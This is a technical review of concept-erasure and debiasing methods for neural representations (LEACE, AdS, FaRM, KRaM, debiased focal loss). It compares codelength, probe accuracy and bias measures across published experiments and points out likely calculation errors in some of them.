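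Quirke and Belrose attribute the high total to the long early period of high loss. Only the loss at the end of each training run counts toward the codelength, so a plateau lengthens the code when networks trained on smaller portions of the data never get past it, either because they have too few examples or because training stops too soon. The invented figures below show the effect for 50,000 labels from ten classes.

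| Labels | Loss per label, unedited | Bits, unedited | Loss per label, edited | Bits, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 12,500 | 2.8 | 35,000 | 3.3 | 41,250 |
| Next 12,500 | 2.2 | 27,500 | 3.2 | 40,000 |
| Last 25,000 | 1.8 | 45,000 | 1.4 | 35,000 |
| **Total** | | **107,500** | | **116,250** |

The edit lengthens the code by 8%. Suppose a final network, trained on all 50,000 images, has a held-out loss of 1.5 bits per label on unedited images and 0.5 bits on edited ones. The strict online code doesn't use this network, because no labels remain to be sent, so its lower loss on edited images doesn't affect the total.

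Donoway and colleagues split the total codelength into bits for the labels, calculated from the final held-out loss, and bits for the model. Here, the edit reduces the bits for the labels from 75,000 to 25,000 but raises the bits for the model from 32,500 to 91,250. The class has become harder to learn from a few examples and easier to predict with many, so an attacker with a large labelled dataset would benefit from the edit even though the total code is longer.

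The real Swin results follow the same pattern if the final loss was also lower on the normalised images. In that case, the label part of the codelength fell while the total rose by 0.90, so the model part must have risen by more than 0.90. The ConvNeXt results don't need this correction because both the final loss and the codelength fell.

### When a harmless edit makes learning easier

ALF-QLEACE is a clearer case of further erasure shortening the code. It applies LEACE and then deletes more directions, so its images can't contain more information about the class than LEACE's do. Yet Quirke and Belrose found that it usually lengthened the code by less than LEACE alone. The extra deletion apparently helped learning more than the loss of information hurt it.

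Quirke and Belrose suspected that ALF-QLEACE's extra step works like normalisation. The directions it deletes tend to have high variance, and removing them makes the remaining variation more even, which often helps networks train. If so, normalising the images beforehand should remove ALF-QLEACE's advantage. It did for the MLP, where ALF-QLEACE then gave a longer code than LEACE (8.94 compared with 8.49), but not for the ConvNeXt, where ALF-QLEACE gave 4.92, below LEACE's 5.20 and the 5.09 for unedited images. The Swin's result varied too much between seeds to support either conclusion, and Quirke and Belrose call the test ambiguous.

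The ConvNeXt's codelength falls only slightly, from 5.09 to 4.92, but the fall shows why a shorter code is not enough to diagnose backfiring. Quirke and Belrose are inconsistent about which methods backfire. In their conclusion they refer to backfiring in all the quadratic methods, but in their results they report it only for QLEACE, and in their introduction they explain that ALF-QLEACE can't cause it.

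Quirke and Belrose trust LEACE more because it lengthened the code in every architecture and dataset, with little variation across widths and depths. Widening the networks beyond about 500 to 1,000 neurons didn't shorten the code for either the original or the LEACE-edited images, so they suggest that the edited images would be harder to learn even for an infinitely wide network. The normalised results support this conclusion more strongly for some architectures than for others. LEACE added 1.35 to the MLP's total but only 0.11 to the ConvNeXt's, less than the variation of 0.15 reported for the ConvNeXt's LEACE figure.

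### From images to erased representations

A language model's representation comes from long training, and a small probe can often read a concept from it with few examples. Pixels are much rawer, so the networks in these experiments had to learn to process images as well as predict the class. Their codelengths therefore include much learning that a probe on a good text representation wouldn't need.

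The erased concept in these datasets is also unusual because it is the class, which is the main subject of the picture. Someone who erases gender from a biography, by contrast, wants to keep the person's profession and everything else in the text. Quirke and Belrose deliberately left shapes and other higher-order structure in place to test whether networks could still learn from them, so a substantial saving after LEACE is unsurprising.

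The experiment also compared codelengths with final losses, not with the accuracy of a newly trained probe near chance, so it can't settle whether codelength reveals information that an accuracy test would miss. The nearest case is the MLP trained on normalised QLEACE images, where codelength showed almost no class information. The ConvNeXt did learn to predict the class from these images, but its final loss was lower than on unedited images, so an ordinary test with the same network would probably have revealed the information too.

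## Measurements on text representations scrubbed of demographic attributes

In 2021 Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reported F1 and online codelength for text representations from which they had tried to remove gender, race or age. Their method, Adversarial Scrubber (AdS), applies adversarial training to BERT while fine-tuning it on a task, such as predicting someone's profession.

The AdS experiments covered eight datasets and measured four representations for each, including BERT's before any fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after scrubbing. The probe was the default neural network in the Python library scikit-learn, which has one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Three of the datasets also appear in later work by the same group. PAN16 contains tweets labelled with the author's gender and age, DIAL contains tweets with dialect as a proxy for race, and Biographies is the *Bias in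 Bios* data.

| Attribute | Representations compared | F1 | Codelength (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, PAN16 | Pretrained, then scrubbed | 60.9, then 48.6 | 300.5, then 313.9 |
| Race, DIAL | Pretrained, then scrubbed | 74.3, then 58.2 | 242.6, then 290.6 |
| Gender, Biographies | Fine-tuned, then scrubbed | 62.3, then 57.1 | 448.9, then 449.5 |

On PAN16 and DIAL, F1 fell and the codelength increased, as expected if AdS had removed information. On Biographies, F1 fell by 5.2 points but the codelength increased by only 0.1%. Either the scrubbing made little difference or the codelength did not reflect it.

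The choice of baseline matters a great deal for Biographies. Encoding gender from the pretrained representations took only 27.6 kilobits, so ordinary fine-tuning on professions accounts for nearly all of the increase to 449.5. Comparing the scrubbed representations only with the pretrained ones would make this increase look like an effect of AdS.

### FaRM and a different kind of bit

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, introduced a second eraser, FaRM (fairness-aware rate maximisation). It needs no adversary. Instead it uses a quantity called the coding rate, which is also a number of bits but shouldn't be confused with the codelength of the labels. The coding rate is roughly the number of bits per vector needed to store the representations themselves to a given precision. For $n$ vectors of $d$ numbers each, arranged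 as the columns of $Z$, and a precision of $\epsilon$, it is

$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det\left(I + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}\,ZZ^\top\right)$$

Vectors that are all alike have a low rate, and vectors that spread out in many directions have a high one. FaRM also calculates the rate separately within each protected group and takes the average, weighted by group size:

$$R^c(Z) = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{2n}\log_2\det\left(I + \frac{d}{n_j\epsilon^2}\,Z_jZ_j^\top\right)$$

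where $Z_j$ contains the $n_j$ vectors of group $j$. When the edited representations should be useful for any later task, FaRM trains a network to maximise $R^c + R$. This scatters the members of each group while keeping the whole set varied. When there is one known task, it instead maximises

$$-\text{task loss} + \lambda\,(R^c - R)$$

so that each group spreads out but the whole set doesn't, which pushes the groups to overlap. The normalisation of the vectors matters because the rates depend on their scale.

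A good score on this objective doesn't guarantee erasure. Suppose men's vectors are spread evenly over one half of a sphere and women's over the opposite half. The rates depend only on products of coordinates, which are the same for a vector and its opposite. Both rates are therefore as high as if each group covered the whole sphere, and the difference $R^c - R$ is zero, its maximum. Yet a linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly, so an independent probe is still necessary.

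Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi first tested FaRM on GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-biased, female-biased and neutral words. A nonlinear probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 86.3% after INLP and 53.9% after FaRM, while the codelength rose from 0.1 kilobits to 8.6 and 24.6 respectively. By both measures, FaRM removed more gender information than INLP. A third measure, which checks whether automatic clustering recovers the gender groups, fell from 99.9% to 0.31% after INLP, so clustering alone would not have revealed the gender information that the probe could still detect.

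When there was no task to protect, FaRM removed much of the information about profession along with gender. On BERT representations of biographies, a nonlinear probe predicted gender with 94.9% accuracy after INLP and 55.6% after FaRM, compared with a majority baseline of 53.9%. Profession accuracy fell from 80.9% before erasure to 77.8% after INLP and 55.8% after FaRM.

The version with a task avoids this loss. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi compared it with AdS. Each cell below gives the F1 gap from the majority baseline in points, then the codelength in kilobits.

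| Attribute | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT | AdS | FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, DIAL sentiment task | 10.9; 242.6 | 18.4; 176.2 | 5.2; 290.6 | 0.2; 296.5 |
| Race, DIAL mention task | 24.6; 258.8 | 28.7; 199.2 | 21.7; 270.3 | 0.3; 324.8 |
| Gender, PAN16 | 7.4; 300.5 | 15.1; 267.6 | 4.9; 313.9 | 0.0; 312.4 |
| Age, PAN16 | 6.1; 302.0 | 7.4; 295.4 | 1.1; 315.1 | 0.0; 312.6 |
| Gender, Biographies | 45.2; 27.6 | 8.3; 448.9 | 3.1; 449.5 | 7.4; 460.3 |

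For race in the mention task, F1 and codelength both show a large difference between AdS and FaRM. After AdS, F1 was still 21.7 points from the baseline, only slightly closer than with the pretrained model, so F1 alone was enough to reveal the leak. The code for AdS was also 17% shorter than FaRM's.

The published F1 gaps seem to be absolute differences from a baseline. On PAN16 gender, F1 is 60.9 for the pretrained model and 48.6 for AdS, which fits the two published gaps only if the baseline is 53.5 and AdS scores 4.9 points below it. Race in the DIAL sentiment task fits the same pattern, with a baseline of 63.4. A probe that has learned nothing can easily score below the majority share if it doesn't always guess the majority class, since tossing a coin would give about 50. FaRM's gap of 0.0 on PAN16 gender and AdS's gap of 4.9 are therefore both what one might see if no gender information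 remained, even though FaRM's looks better.

### Almost two bits for a one-bit label

The AdS codelengths look strangely high when divided by the number of labels. After scrubbing, encoding two-class attributes took between 1.74 and 1.97 bits per label, although the uniform code needs only 1. Even from the pretrained PAN16 representations, encoding gender took 1.87 bits per label, although F1 was about 11 points above random guessing.

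An overconfident probe could produce such numbers. A probe that is right 61% of the time but assigns its guesses a probability of 96% uses about 1.87 bits per label. If it assigned the same guesses a probability of 61%, it would use 0.97 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit per label of a uniform code.

However, the totals are too regular for overconfidence to be the most likely explanation. PAN16 has 160,000 labels in the single-attribute experiments, and FaRM's totals where the F1 gap was zero are 312.4 and 312.6 kilobits. In another experiment, which erased age and gender together, there are 120,000 labels and the totals are between 234.2 and 234.6. If every label took 2 bits and a kilobit meant 1,024 bits, the totals would be 312.5 and 234.4. If labels for the four groups formed by combining age and gender took 4 bits each, the total would be 468.8, and the published totals are 468.0 and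 467.7.

The standard block schedule suggests where the extra factor of two comes from. Its blocks end at percentages of the data that add up to almost exactly 200%. If the program scored each probe on all the labels up to the end of the next block, instead of only the new ones, it would count each label about twice on average. A probe that learns nothing would then score about 1.95 bits per label in the published units.

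This is an inference from the published numbers, because the instructions Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi provide with FaRM's code explain how to run the experiments but not how to calculate codelength. The pretrained model's gender result is also consistent with it. Its 300.5 kilobits are 0.96 of the no-information level, and a calibrated probe with 61% accuracy would need 0.97 bits per label. So the pretrained PAN16 representations probably shortened the code for gender, even though the published total seems to show the opposite.

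Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi expect successful debiasing to give the protected attribute a large codelength, but they set no upper limit, which their totals need. Once a code is as long as it would be without the representations, further increases measure the probe's errors. AdS's code for age on PAN16 is 2.5 kilobits longer than FaRM's, but it is above the no-information level of 312.5 kilobits, so the extra length isn't evidence that AdS removed more.

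The four-group codelengths need even more caution, because the one for AdS is hard to reconcile with its codelength for age alone. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report 118.5 kilobits for AdS on age and gender together, but AdS took 231.5 kilobits for age alone. A probe that predicts both attributes can also predict age by adding its probabilities for men and women, and the resulting code for age can't be longer than the code for both. It would be very odd for a similar probe to need almost twice as many bits for age alone. The number of labels or the calculation probably differed, so the roughly fourfold gap between AdS and one version of FaRM, which took 468.0 kilobits, may not reflect a fourfold difference in leakage. F1 is a safer guide here, and it was 9.1 points from the baseline for AdS and 0.7 points for that version of FaRM.

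### Memorised labels and different people

Double counting would also remove online coding's protection against memorised labels. If the program rescored the earlier labels, half of the total codelength would come from labels the probe had already trained on, and memorising them would reduce the total. A saving could then appear even when the representations contained no information about the attribute.

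This possibility makes FaRM's result on PAN16 look stronger. The probe's total codelength stayed at the no-information level even though it had probably trained on half of the labels it scored. The simplest explanation is that the vectors hardly differed except in task information, so the probe couldn't even memorise the gender labels. The task labels took only 1.7 kilobits to encode.

FaRM's F1 and codelength on the DIAL sentiment task also don't match. Its representations gave an F1 of 73.2 for sentiment, but encoding the sentiment labels took only 17.9 kilobits, about 6% of the codelength for the race labels. Both figures can't come from the same set of tweets if F1 is close to accuracy. With two classes, a wrong guess adds at least 1 bit, so a probe that is wrong about 27% of the time uses at least 0.27 bits per label. Even if half of the scored labels were memorised and added nothing,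 the average would be at least 0.13 bits, or 13% of the uniform code.

The codelengths were therefore almost certainly measured on tweets the encoder had trained on, while F1 was measured on new ones. The encoder had learned the sentiment of its training tweets, and a probe could recover it with very few bits. FaRM and AdS had also used the race, gender or age labels of their training examples to hide those attributes, so a codelength measured on the same examples is weak evidence of how well the erasure works for other people. Elazar and Goldberg had found that race leaked more from tweets not used in adversarial training.

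### When F1 is close to the baseline

FaRM brought F1 within 0.3 points of the baseline on both DIAL tasks, but the codelength of the race labels was 296.5 kilobits for the sentiment task and 324.8 for the mention task. If both tasks used the same number of tweets and the same mix of dialects, the shorter code for the sentiment task would suggest that its representations still held some information about race, even though F1 was close to the baseline.

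The numbers of tweets or the proportions of the two dialects probably differ. In the sentiment task, the pretrained model's code is 0.82 times as long as FaRM's. A calibrated probe that was right 74.3% of the time, matching the pretrained model's F1, would also need 0.82 bits per label. So 296.5 kilobits may be the code length for these labels when no information about race is left. Without the losses on each block or a total for shuffled labels, this difference is weak evidence of a hidden leak.

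The biographies are a better case. After scrubbing with AdS, F1 was only 3.1 points above the baseline. A probe that was equally confident about everyone and right 57.1% of the time could save at most 1.5% of the uniform code. But the measured total is about 10% below what double counting would produce if the probe learned nothing.

Some information about gender must have remained, because all three trained encoders preserved profession almost perfectly (F1 of 99.9). Profession strongly predicts gender for nurses and surgeons but only weakly for many others, so a probe can be confident about a few professions while doing little better than guessing overall. This confidence improves the probe's log loss but has little effect on its F1.

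The fairness results make a rough estimate possible. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi report demographic parity, which here adds up the differences between the shares of men and women that the classifier assigns to each profession. For AdS the sum is 0.45. Since the predictions are almost all correct, this must be close to the real difference between men's and women's professions. With equal numbers of men and women, someone who knew only a person's profession could guess their gender with an accuracy of

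$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.45}{4} \approx 61\%$$

The fine-tuned model's F1 of 62.3 and FaRM's of about 61.4 are close to this. AdS's F1 is lower, at 57.1, but its representations reveal profession just as well, so a better probe could presumably have scored higher. The drop from 62.3 to 57.1 is therefore doubtful evidence that AdS removed gender information, and the almost unchanged codelength is more believable.

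The same difference in professions implies between about 0.04 and 0.23 bits of information about gender per person, so a saving of 10% is plausible. Memorised training labels could explain some of that saving, but the published totals aren't enough to tell how much. The profession score proves that some information about gender survived erasure, regardless of what the gender probe found.

F1 and codelength also rank the erasers differently on this dataset. AdS is 3.1 points from the F1 baseline and FaRM is 7.4 points from it, but FaRM has the longer code, at 460.3 kilobits compared with 449.5 for AdS. Neither ranking is very reliable, because both erasers left profession information in the representations, and differences of this size could come from how confident the probe was or how much it memorised.

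Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi also used codelength to check how FaRM depends on $\lambda$, the weight of the erasure term. The codelengths for the task and the protected attribute changed little when $\lambda$ was between 0.0001 and 1. When $\lambda$ was 10, the codelength for the task labels became much longer because the model didn't learn the task. Codelength is useful for such comparisons even if its absolute level is wrong, as long as the labels, probe and calculation stay the same.

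### From groups to continuous concepts

FaRM divides people into groups, which suits gender labels better than ages or scores. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) introduced a successor, KRaM, that also handles continuous concepts and concepts described by several numbers. It replaces group membership with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two people's concept values are. A 30-year-old can then count as more similar to a 32-year-old than to a 70-year-old, without an arbitrary boundary between young and old.

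KRaM increases the coding rate among people with similar concept values. Since this could also enlarge the whole space of representations, it adds a penalty for moving the overall coding rate away from its original value. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\max_\theta \; R(Z \mid K) - \lambda\,|R(Z) - b|$$

where $\theta$ are the eraser's weights, $K$ contains the similarities and $b$ is the coding rate of the original representations.

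The uniform code has no direct equivalent for concepts such as age or income, because an exact age has no fixed number of classes. An experimenter has to choose a precision, such as whole years, or group the ages. Coarse groups might hide a leak that finer ones would reveal, while very fine groups leave the probe few examples of each to learn from. A codelength for age or income after erasure therefore needs to be reported with the precision used to encode the attribute.

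### Measures in recent erasure papers

In 2026, the usual evidence of leftover concept information was still how well newly trained probes could predict the concept. Avitan and colleagues describe two standard metrics in the erasure literature: target leakage, which is the fresh-probe score described earlier, and surgicality, which is how well probes predict other concepts that the eraser should have left intact. They apply both metrics to 80 settings with images of faces as well as to the language models.

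Their eraser, MANCE, also uses nonlinear probes during erasure. It trains a probe, moves each representation in a direction that weakens the probe's prediction, and repeats. To protect other concepts, it allows only directions in which nearby unedited representations also vary. Every eight rounds it trains a new probe from scratch, because a new probe may find information the previous one missed. The eraser and the audit therefore use similar kinds of classifier, so a low leakage score may partly reflect erasure tailored to that kind.

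Avitan and colleagues also point out that another recent eraser, Obliviator, may not return vectors with the original number of dimensions. This makes it harder to put an edited vector back into the language model. It would also complicate comparing codelengths, since having fewer dimensions can by itself shorten the code.

Other recent measures include accuracy across three probe families, training accuracy and, in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, codelength. So codelength is still in use, but it isn't one of the two metrics that Avitan and colleagues call standard.

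*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses mutual information instead and asks how little of the concept an eraser can leave if it must preserve a given amount of everything else. Let $X$ be the original representation, $A$ the concept and $u$ the number of bits about $X$ that the edited version preserves. Under the paper's assumptions, which include a finite number of possible representations and no overlap between the groups, the smallest possible leakage $\epsilon(u)$ satisfies

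$$\max\{0,\; u - H(X \mid A)\} \;\le\; \epsilon(u) \;\le\; \frac{u\,I(A;X)}{H(X)}$$

Suppose there are 16 equally common representations, eight for men and eight for women. The representation has 4 bits of uncertainty, of which 1 concerns gender and 3 concern everything else. An eraser that preserves 3.5 bits must leave at least 0.5 bits about gender. With 10,000 people, a probe with the correct probabilities could then save at least 5,000 bits when encoding their genders. Depending on the data, an eraser that preserves 3 bits might leave none about gender.

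A codelength can be compared with these limits as well as with the uniform code. If an eraser must preserve information tied to gender, as AdS and FaRM did with professions, some saving over the uniform code is unavoidable, and a better eraser can only approach the minimum saving. That minimum is difficult to calculate for real text, and the paper derives its erasers from the bounds instead of optimising estimates of mutual information directly.

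## Codelength compared with behaviour in debiased language models

AdS and FaRM are meant to remove an attribute from a model's representations. Other debiasing methods change the training to make the model's predictions less biased, whatever happens to its representations. Researchers can use these methods to compare codelength with the model's behaviour. But the methods aren't designed to erase anything, so a short code afterwards doesn't mean they have failed.

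### Shortcuts in language inference

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied shortcuts that BERT learns from its training data. In language inference, a model classifies whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the standard datasets SNLI and MNLI, a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise tends to follow from it. A model that relies on this overlap will wrongly infer from "The judge thanked the baker" that the baker thanked the judge. The HANS test set contains many examples where the overlap is misleading, so accuracy on them shows how far a model has stopped using the shortcut.

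The study covered two other shortcuts. In one, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, which the paper calls a subsequence. In the other, words such as "not" and "never" suggest a contradiction or, in the fact-checking dataset FEVER, a false claim.

All the debiasing methods use a weak model that picks up the shortcut, and then train the main model to depend on it less. Debiased focal loss does this by giving each training example a weight:

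$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\,\log p_m$$

Here $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct answer, and $\gamma$ is the focusing parameter. When $\gamma$ is 1, an example where the shortcut works and $p_b$ is 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, while an example where the shortcut fails and $p_b$ is 0.2 has a weight of 0.8, eight times as much. When $\gamma$ is 4, the second example has about 4,100 times the weight of the first.

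Mendelson and Belinkov trained each model with five random seeds. They then trained a linear probe on BERT's summary vector for each sentence pair to predict whether the pair had the shortcut's cue. Half the pairs had the cue. The table shows some of their results for word overlap on MNLI.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on HANS traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | not reported |
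| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4% | not reported |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Focal loss, weak model trained first | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Focal loss, both models trained together | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

The models that made the fewest errors on the trap examples represented word overlap most clearly. All eight debiased models had higher compression than the ordinary one and did better on these examples. One possible explanation is that a model has to detect overlap to discount it. Mendelson and Belinkov say that the extra information isn't necessarily harmful and may help the model generalise.

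Codelength wasn't needed to discover this, because probe accuracy also rose in all eight models. Accuracy was also far above chance, so the experiment doesn't test whether codelength can detect information that a near-chance probe misses.

### Correlations across a few models

For each shortcut and dataset, Mendelson and Belinkov calculated the correlation between compression and robustness. They measured robustness as the improvement over the ordinary model on a test set where the shortcut doesn't help.

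| Shortcut | Dataset | Debiased models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative words | SNLI | 6 | 0.757 |
| Negative words | MNLI | 7 | −0.257 |
| Negative words | FEVER | 7 | 0.289 |
| Word overlap | SNLI | 7 | 0.752 |
| Word overlap | MNLI | 8 | 0.358 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 7 | 0.672 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 8 | 0.626 |

Six of the seven correlations are positive, but none is statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation above 0.754 with seven models or above 0.811 with six. The tasks also share datasets and debiasing methods, so the seven correlations aren't independent.

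The negative correlation comes from a task in which behaviour barely changed. The ordinary model scored 76.7% on the hard MNLI examples, and the debiased ones scored between 75.6% and 77.8%. Compression still rose from 2.42 in the ordinary model to between 2.60 and 2.85 in the debiased ones. Information about a shortcut can therefore become easier to extract without a clear change in predictions. For word overlap on SNLI, however, two debiased models had lower compression than the ordinary one (4.2 and 4.1, compared with 4.6) but did better on the traps.

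The correlations compare debiased models only with each other, so they leave out the largest difference in behaviour, which is between these models and the ordinary one. Adding the ordinary model to the MNLI word-overlap results raises the correlation, calculated from the published averages, to about 0.66. The evidence that debiasing raises compression is therefore stronger than the evidence that compression can rank debiased models.

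An experiment by Mendelson and Belinkov supports the first of these claims. They kept the debiasing method fixed and raised its focusing parameter from 1 to 4, and compression rose for both word overlap and subsequences. This is more convincing than a comparison of unrelated methods, because only the strength of the debiasing changed. But they plotted compression against the parameter, not against accuracy on the traps, so the experiment links codelength to the strength of the debiasing and only indirectly to behaviour.

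They also checked whether debiasing makes all information easier to extract. They probed the MNLI models for nine linguistic properties, such as verb tense and the number of the subject, and concluded that the differences from the ordinary model were subtle and mostly within the variation between runs. But average compression was slightly higher in the debiased models for all nine properties, so a small part of the increase for the shortcuts may be a general effect.

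### Where is zero?

The models with random weights have suspiciously high compression. They score between 1.37 and 1.40 on most two-class tasks, and 1.47 or 1.48 on the others. Taken literally, a compression of 1.40 means that the representations save 29% of the bits, even though the network has learned nothing.

Savings this large don't fit the probe accuracies, although a small saving would be plausible because a random network passes on some information about its input. If a probe's best guess is wrong for a share $e$ of the examples in a group, encoding their labels takes at least $2e$ bits each. For the MNLI negative-word task, a compression of 1.48 means 0.68 bits per label, so the error rate should be no more than 34%. The probe's error rate was 43%, even though it had trained on more data than any probe that contributed to the codelength.

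A mismatch of units would explain this. Mendelson and Belinkov write the uniform codelength as $|D|\log K$, without giving the base of the logarithm. Machine-learning software usually calculates log loss with natural logarithms. If their program counted the uniform code in bits and the online code in nats, a probe that always predicted 50% would score

$$\frac{\log_2 2}{\ln 2} = \frac{1}{0.693} \approx 1.44$$

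Probes that learn nothing and use extra bits in the early blocks would then score slightly less, as most of the random models do. Dividing the MNLI negative-word score by 1.44 gives 1.03, or 0.97 bits per label, which fits an accuracy of 56.8% much better.

The mismatch is an inference from the published scores, and another mistake could produce similar ones. For example, the last block of the schedule contains 32.4% of the labels, so leaving it out of the online total would give a chance-level probe a compression of 1.48. To find out which logarithm the program used and which blocks it added up, readers can check the code in the bias-probing repository on the research group's GitHub account, technion-cs-nlp.

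Either mistake would leave the comparisons between models largely intact, because a constant factor doesn't change their order or the correlations. It does change how much information seems to be present. With the units corrected, compression for word overlap would rise from 2.2 to 3.4, instead of from 3.2 to 4.9. The difference matters most when the amount of information is near zero, where a reader could mistake a score of 1.4 for leftover information.

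### Near-chance accuracy on swapped words

In one of the nine linguistic tasks, bigram shift, codelength seems to reveal something that accuracy does not. The probe has to tell whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words in a sentence. The debiased models' average accuracy was 51.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but their average compression was 1.67, compared with 1.39 for random weights.

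The units can't explain this gap, because correcting them would change both scores by the same factor. The corrected scores would be 1.16 for the debiased models, a saving of about 14% of the bits, and 0.96 for the random model, which is no saving. Measured by codelength, the debiased models clearly contain information about word order.

However, the accuracy is too low for a saving of that size. If a probe's probabilities are well calibrated, a 14% saving requires an accuracy of at least 57%, or about 71% if the probe is equally confident about every sentence. The codelength and the accuracy therefore probably come from probes that performed differently. The accuracy was measured on new sentences using a final probe, which was trained on all the training data and is not used in the online code. If this probe trained badly or the test sentences differed from the training sentences, the accuracy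 would fall without affecting the codelength.

Pretrained BERT shows the same pattern on the MNLI negative-word task. Its accuracy was lower than the random model's (52.8% compared with 56.8%), but its compression was higher (1.57 compared with 1.48). Both cases would be easier to judge if Mendelson and Belinkov had measured each probe's accuracy on the block it encoded. If those accuracies were well above chance, ordinary accuracy would have found the information too, and the problem would be in the final probe. They also don't report the random model's accuracy on the bigram-shift task, which would show whether 51.6% is better than an untrained network's accuracy.

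### Gender in two tasks

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, applied the same approach to gender. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on training data they had altered in various ways to reduce bias. They then measured the compression of gender with a linear probe and calculated up to ten measures of biased behaviour from the model's predictions.

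The *Bias in Bios* biographies, used for predicting professions, were altered in three ways. Scrubbing deletes first names and gendered words. Subsampling discards biographies until each profession has as many men as women, and oversampling repeats biographies to reach the same balance.

The other task was coreference resolution, in which a model must work out, for instance, whether "she" refers to the physician or the secretary. Orgad and colleagues removed names, added copies of sentences with the genders swapped, or did both. They measured bias by how much better the model did when the correct answer matched a stereotype. The probe had to predict a profession's stereotypical gender from its word's representation, with the pronouns masked. New professions entered the data gradually, so the probe couldn't succeed just by memorising the gender associated with each one.

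They compared compression with CEAT, an established measure of bias in representations that needs no probe. CEAT tests whether career words lie closer to male names, and family words closer to female names, than the other way round.

The next table gives R², the share of the variation in a behavioural measure that a linear fit to compression or CEAT explains. The true positive gap is the difference between men and women in how often the model recognises a profession correctly, summed over all professions. The sufficiency gap measures how much the true professions of men and women differ when the model makes the same prediction for them.

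| Task and behavioural measure | R² with compression | R² with CEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Professions, true positive gap | 0.049 | 0.022 |
| Professions, sufficiency gap | 0.202 | 0.040 |
| Coreference, F1 difference | 0.821 | 0.246 |
| Coreference, true positive gap | 0.817 | 0.297 |
| Coreference, sufficiency gap | 0.825 | 0.287 |

Compression correlates with behaviour more strongly than CEAT does, but it still explains little of the variation for professions. Although each method had ten random seeds, the high R² for coreference mainly reflects the contrast between training with and without gender-swapped sentences, so the result is much weaker than it looks. Both methods that used swapped sentences had a compression of about 1.5 and an F1 difference of about 2.4 points. The other two models had a compression of about 2.0 and differences of 6.6 and 7.3 points.

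The relationship also depends on the measure of behaviour. Some measures track whether the gap between men and women is larger in professions with more women. For coreference, compression explained at most 22% of the variation in these measures. When Orgad and colleagues recalculated them for the biographies using US labour statistics instead of the shares of women in the training data, one relationship disappeared and another became negative.

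Comparing compression with CEAT isn't entirely fair either. Orgad and colleagues calculated compression on the same texts as the behavioural measures, but calculated CEAT on Reddit comments. They acknowledge that this may explain part of compression's advantage.

### When behaviour improved but compression did not

Subsampling reduced biased behaviour in the profession task far more than it reduced compression. To test whether the bias was gone, Orgad and colleagues froze each fine-tuned language model and trained a new classification layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The table gives the summed true positive gap before and after this retraining, and the correlation across professions between the gap and the share of women. This correlation is high when the model favours women in mostly female professions and men in mostly male ones.

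| Data used to fine-tune the language model | Gender compression | Summed gap, before and after | Correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 2.39, 2.48 | 0.76, 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 2.15, 2.59 | 0.73, 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 1.60, 2.16 | 0.32, 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 2.02, 1.99 | 0.70, 0.71 |

After subsampling, the correlation was only 0.32, but retraining the classification layer brought it back to 0.70, so most of the improvement had been in that layer. The scrubbed model had the lowest compression and hardly changed when its classification layer was retrained. Oversampling doubled compression. The oversampled model was slightly less biased than the ordinary one at first, but it became the most biased of the four after retraining.

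After retraining, the order by summed gap matches the order by compression exactly. The R² between compression and this gap rose from 0.049 to 0.449, and the R² for the sufficiency gap rose from 0.202 to 0.567. With DeBERTa, another language model, the same two values also rose, from zero to 0.20 and from 0.02 to 0.25, though the relationship was weaker. In both models, compression explained less of the summed gap in false positives after retraining than before.

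This is better evidence of codelength's usefulness than a correlation with the original behaviour, because it tests what happens when someone reuses the encoder with a new classifier. Compression indicated a problem that the model's own predictions did not. But there were only four kinds of training data, and compression varied a lot between seeds. Its standard deviation for the ordinary model was 1.24, more than twice the average difference between that model and the subsampled one.

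Orgad and colleagues recommend compression as an indicator of gender bias and say that lower compression gives confidence that a model is better. That advice suits a developer who plans to reuse the representations. It is less useful to one who will deploy the model unchanged, because subsampling gave fairer predictions than scrubbing despite having twice the compression.

Behaviour can change greatly without any change in codelength. In a further experiment, Orgad and colleagues kept pretrained RoBERTa frozen and trained only a classifier on top of it. The correlation between the gap and the share of women was 0.84 with the original data and 0.16 with subsampled data. Gender compression was 10.12 in both cases because the representations were identical.

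### Random weights are not always a zero point

The uncertainty about units probably affects these results too, because Orgad and colleagues used Mendelson and Belinkov's implementation of the probe. They report that a probe predicted gender from the scrubbed model with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for the ordinary model. A compression of 1.70 would mean 0.59 bits per label, which would require an accuracy of at least 71%. With the units corrected, it would mean 0.85 bits per label, which is easier to reconcile with 68.8%.

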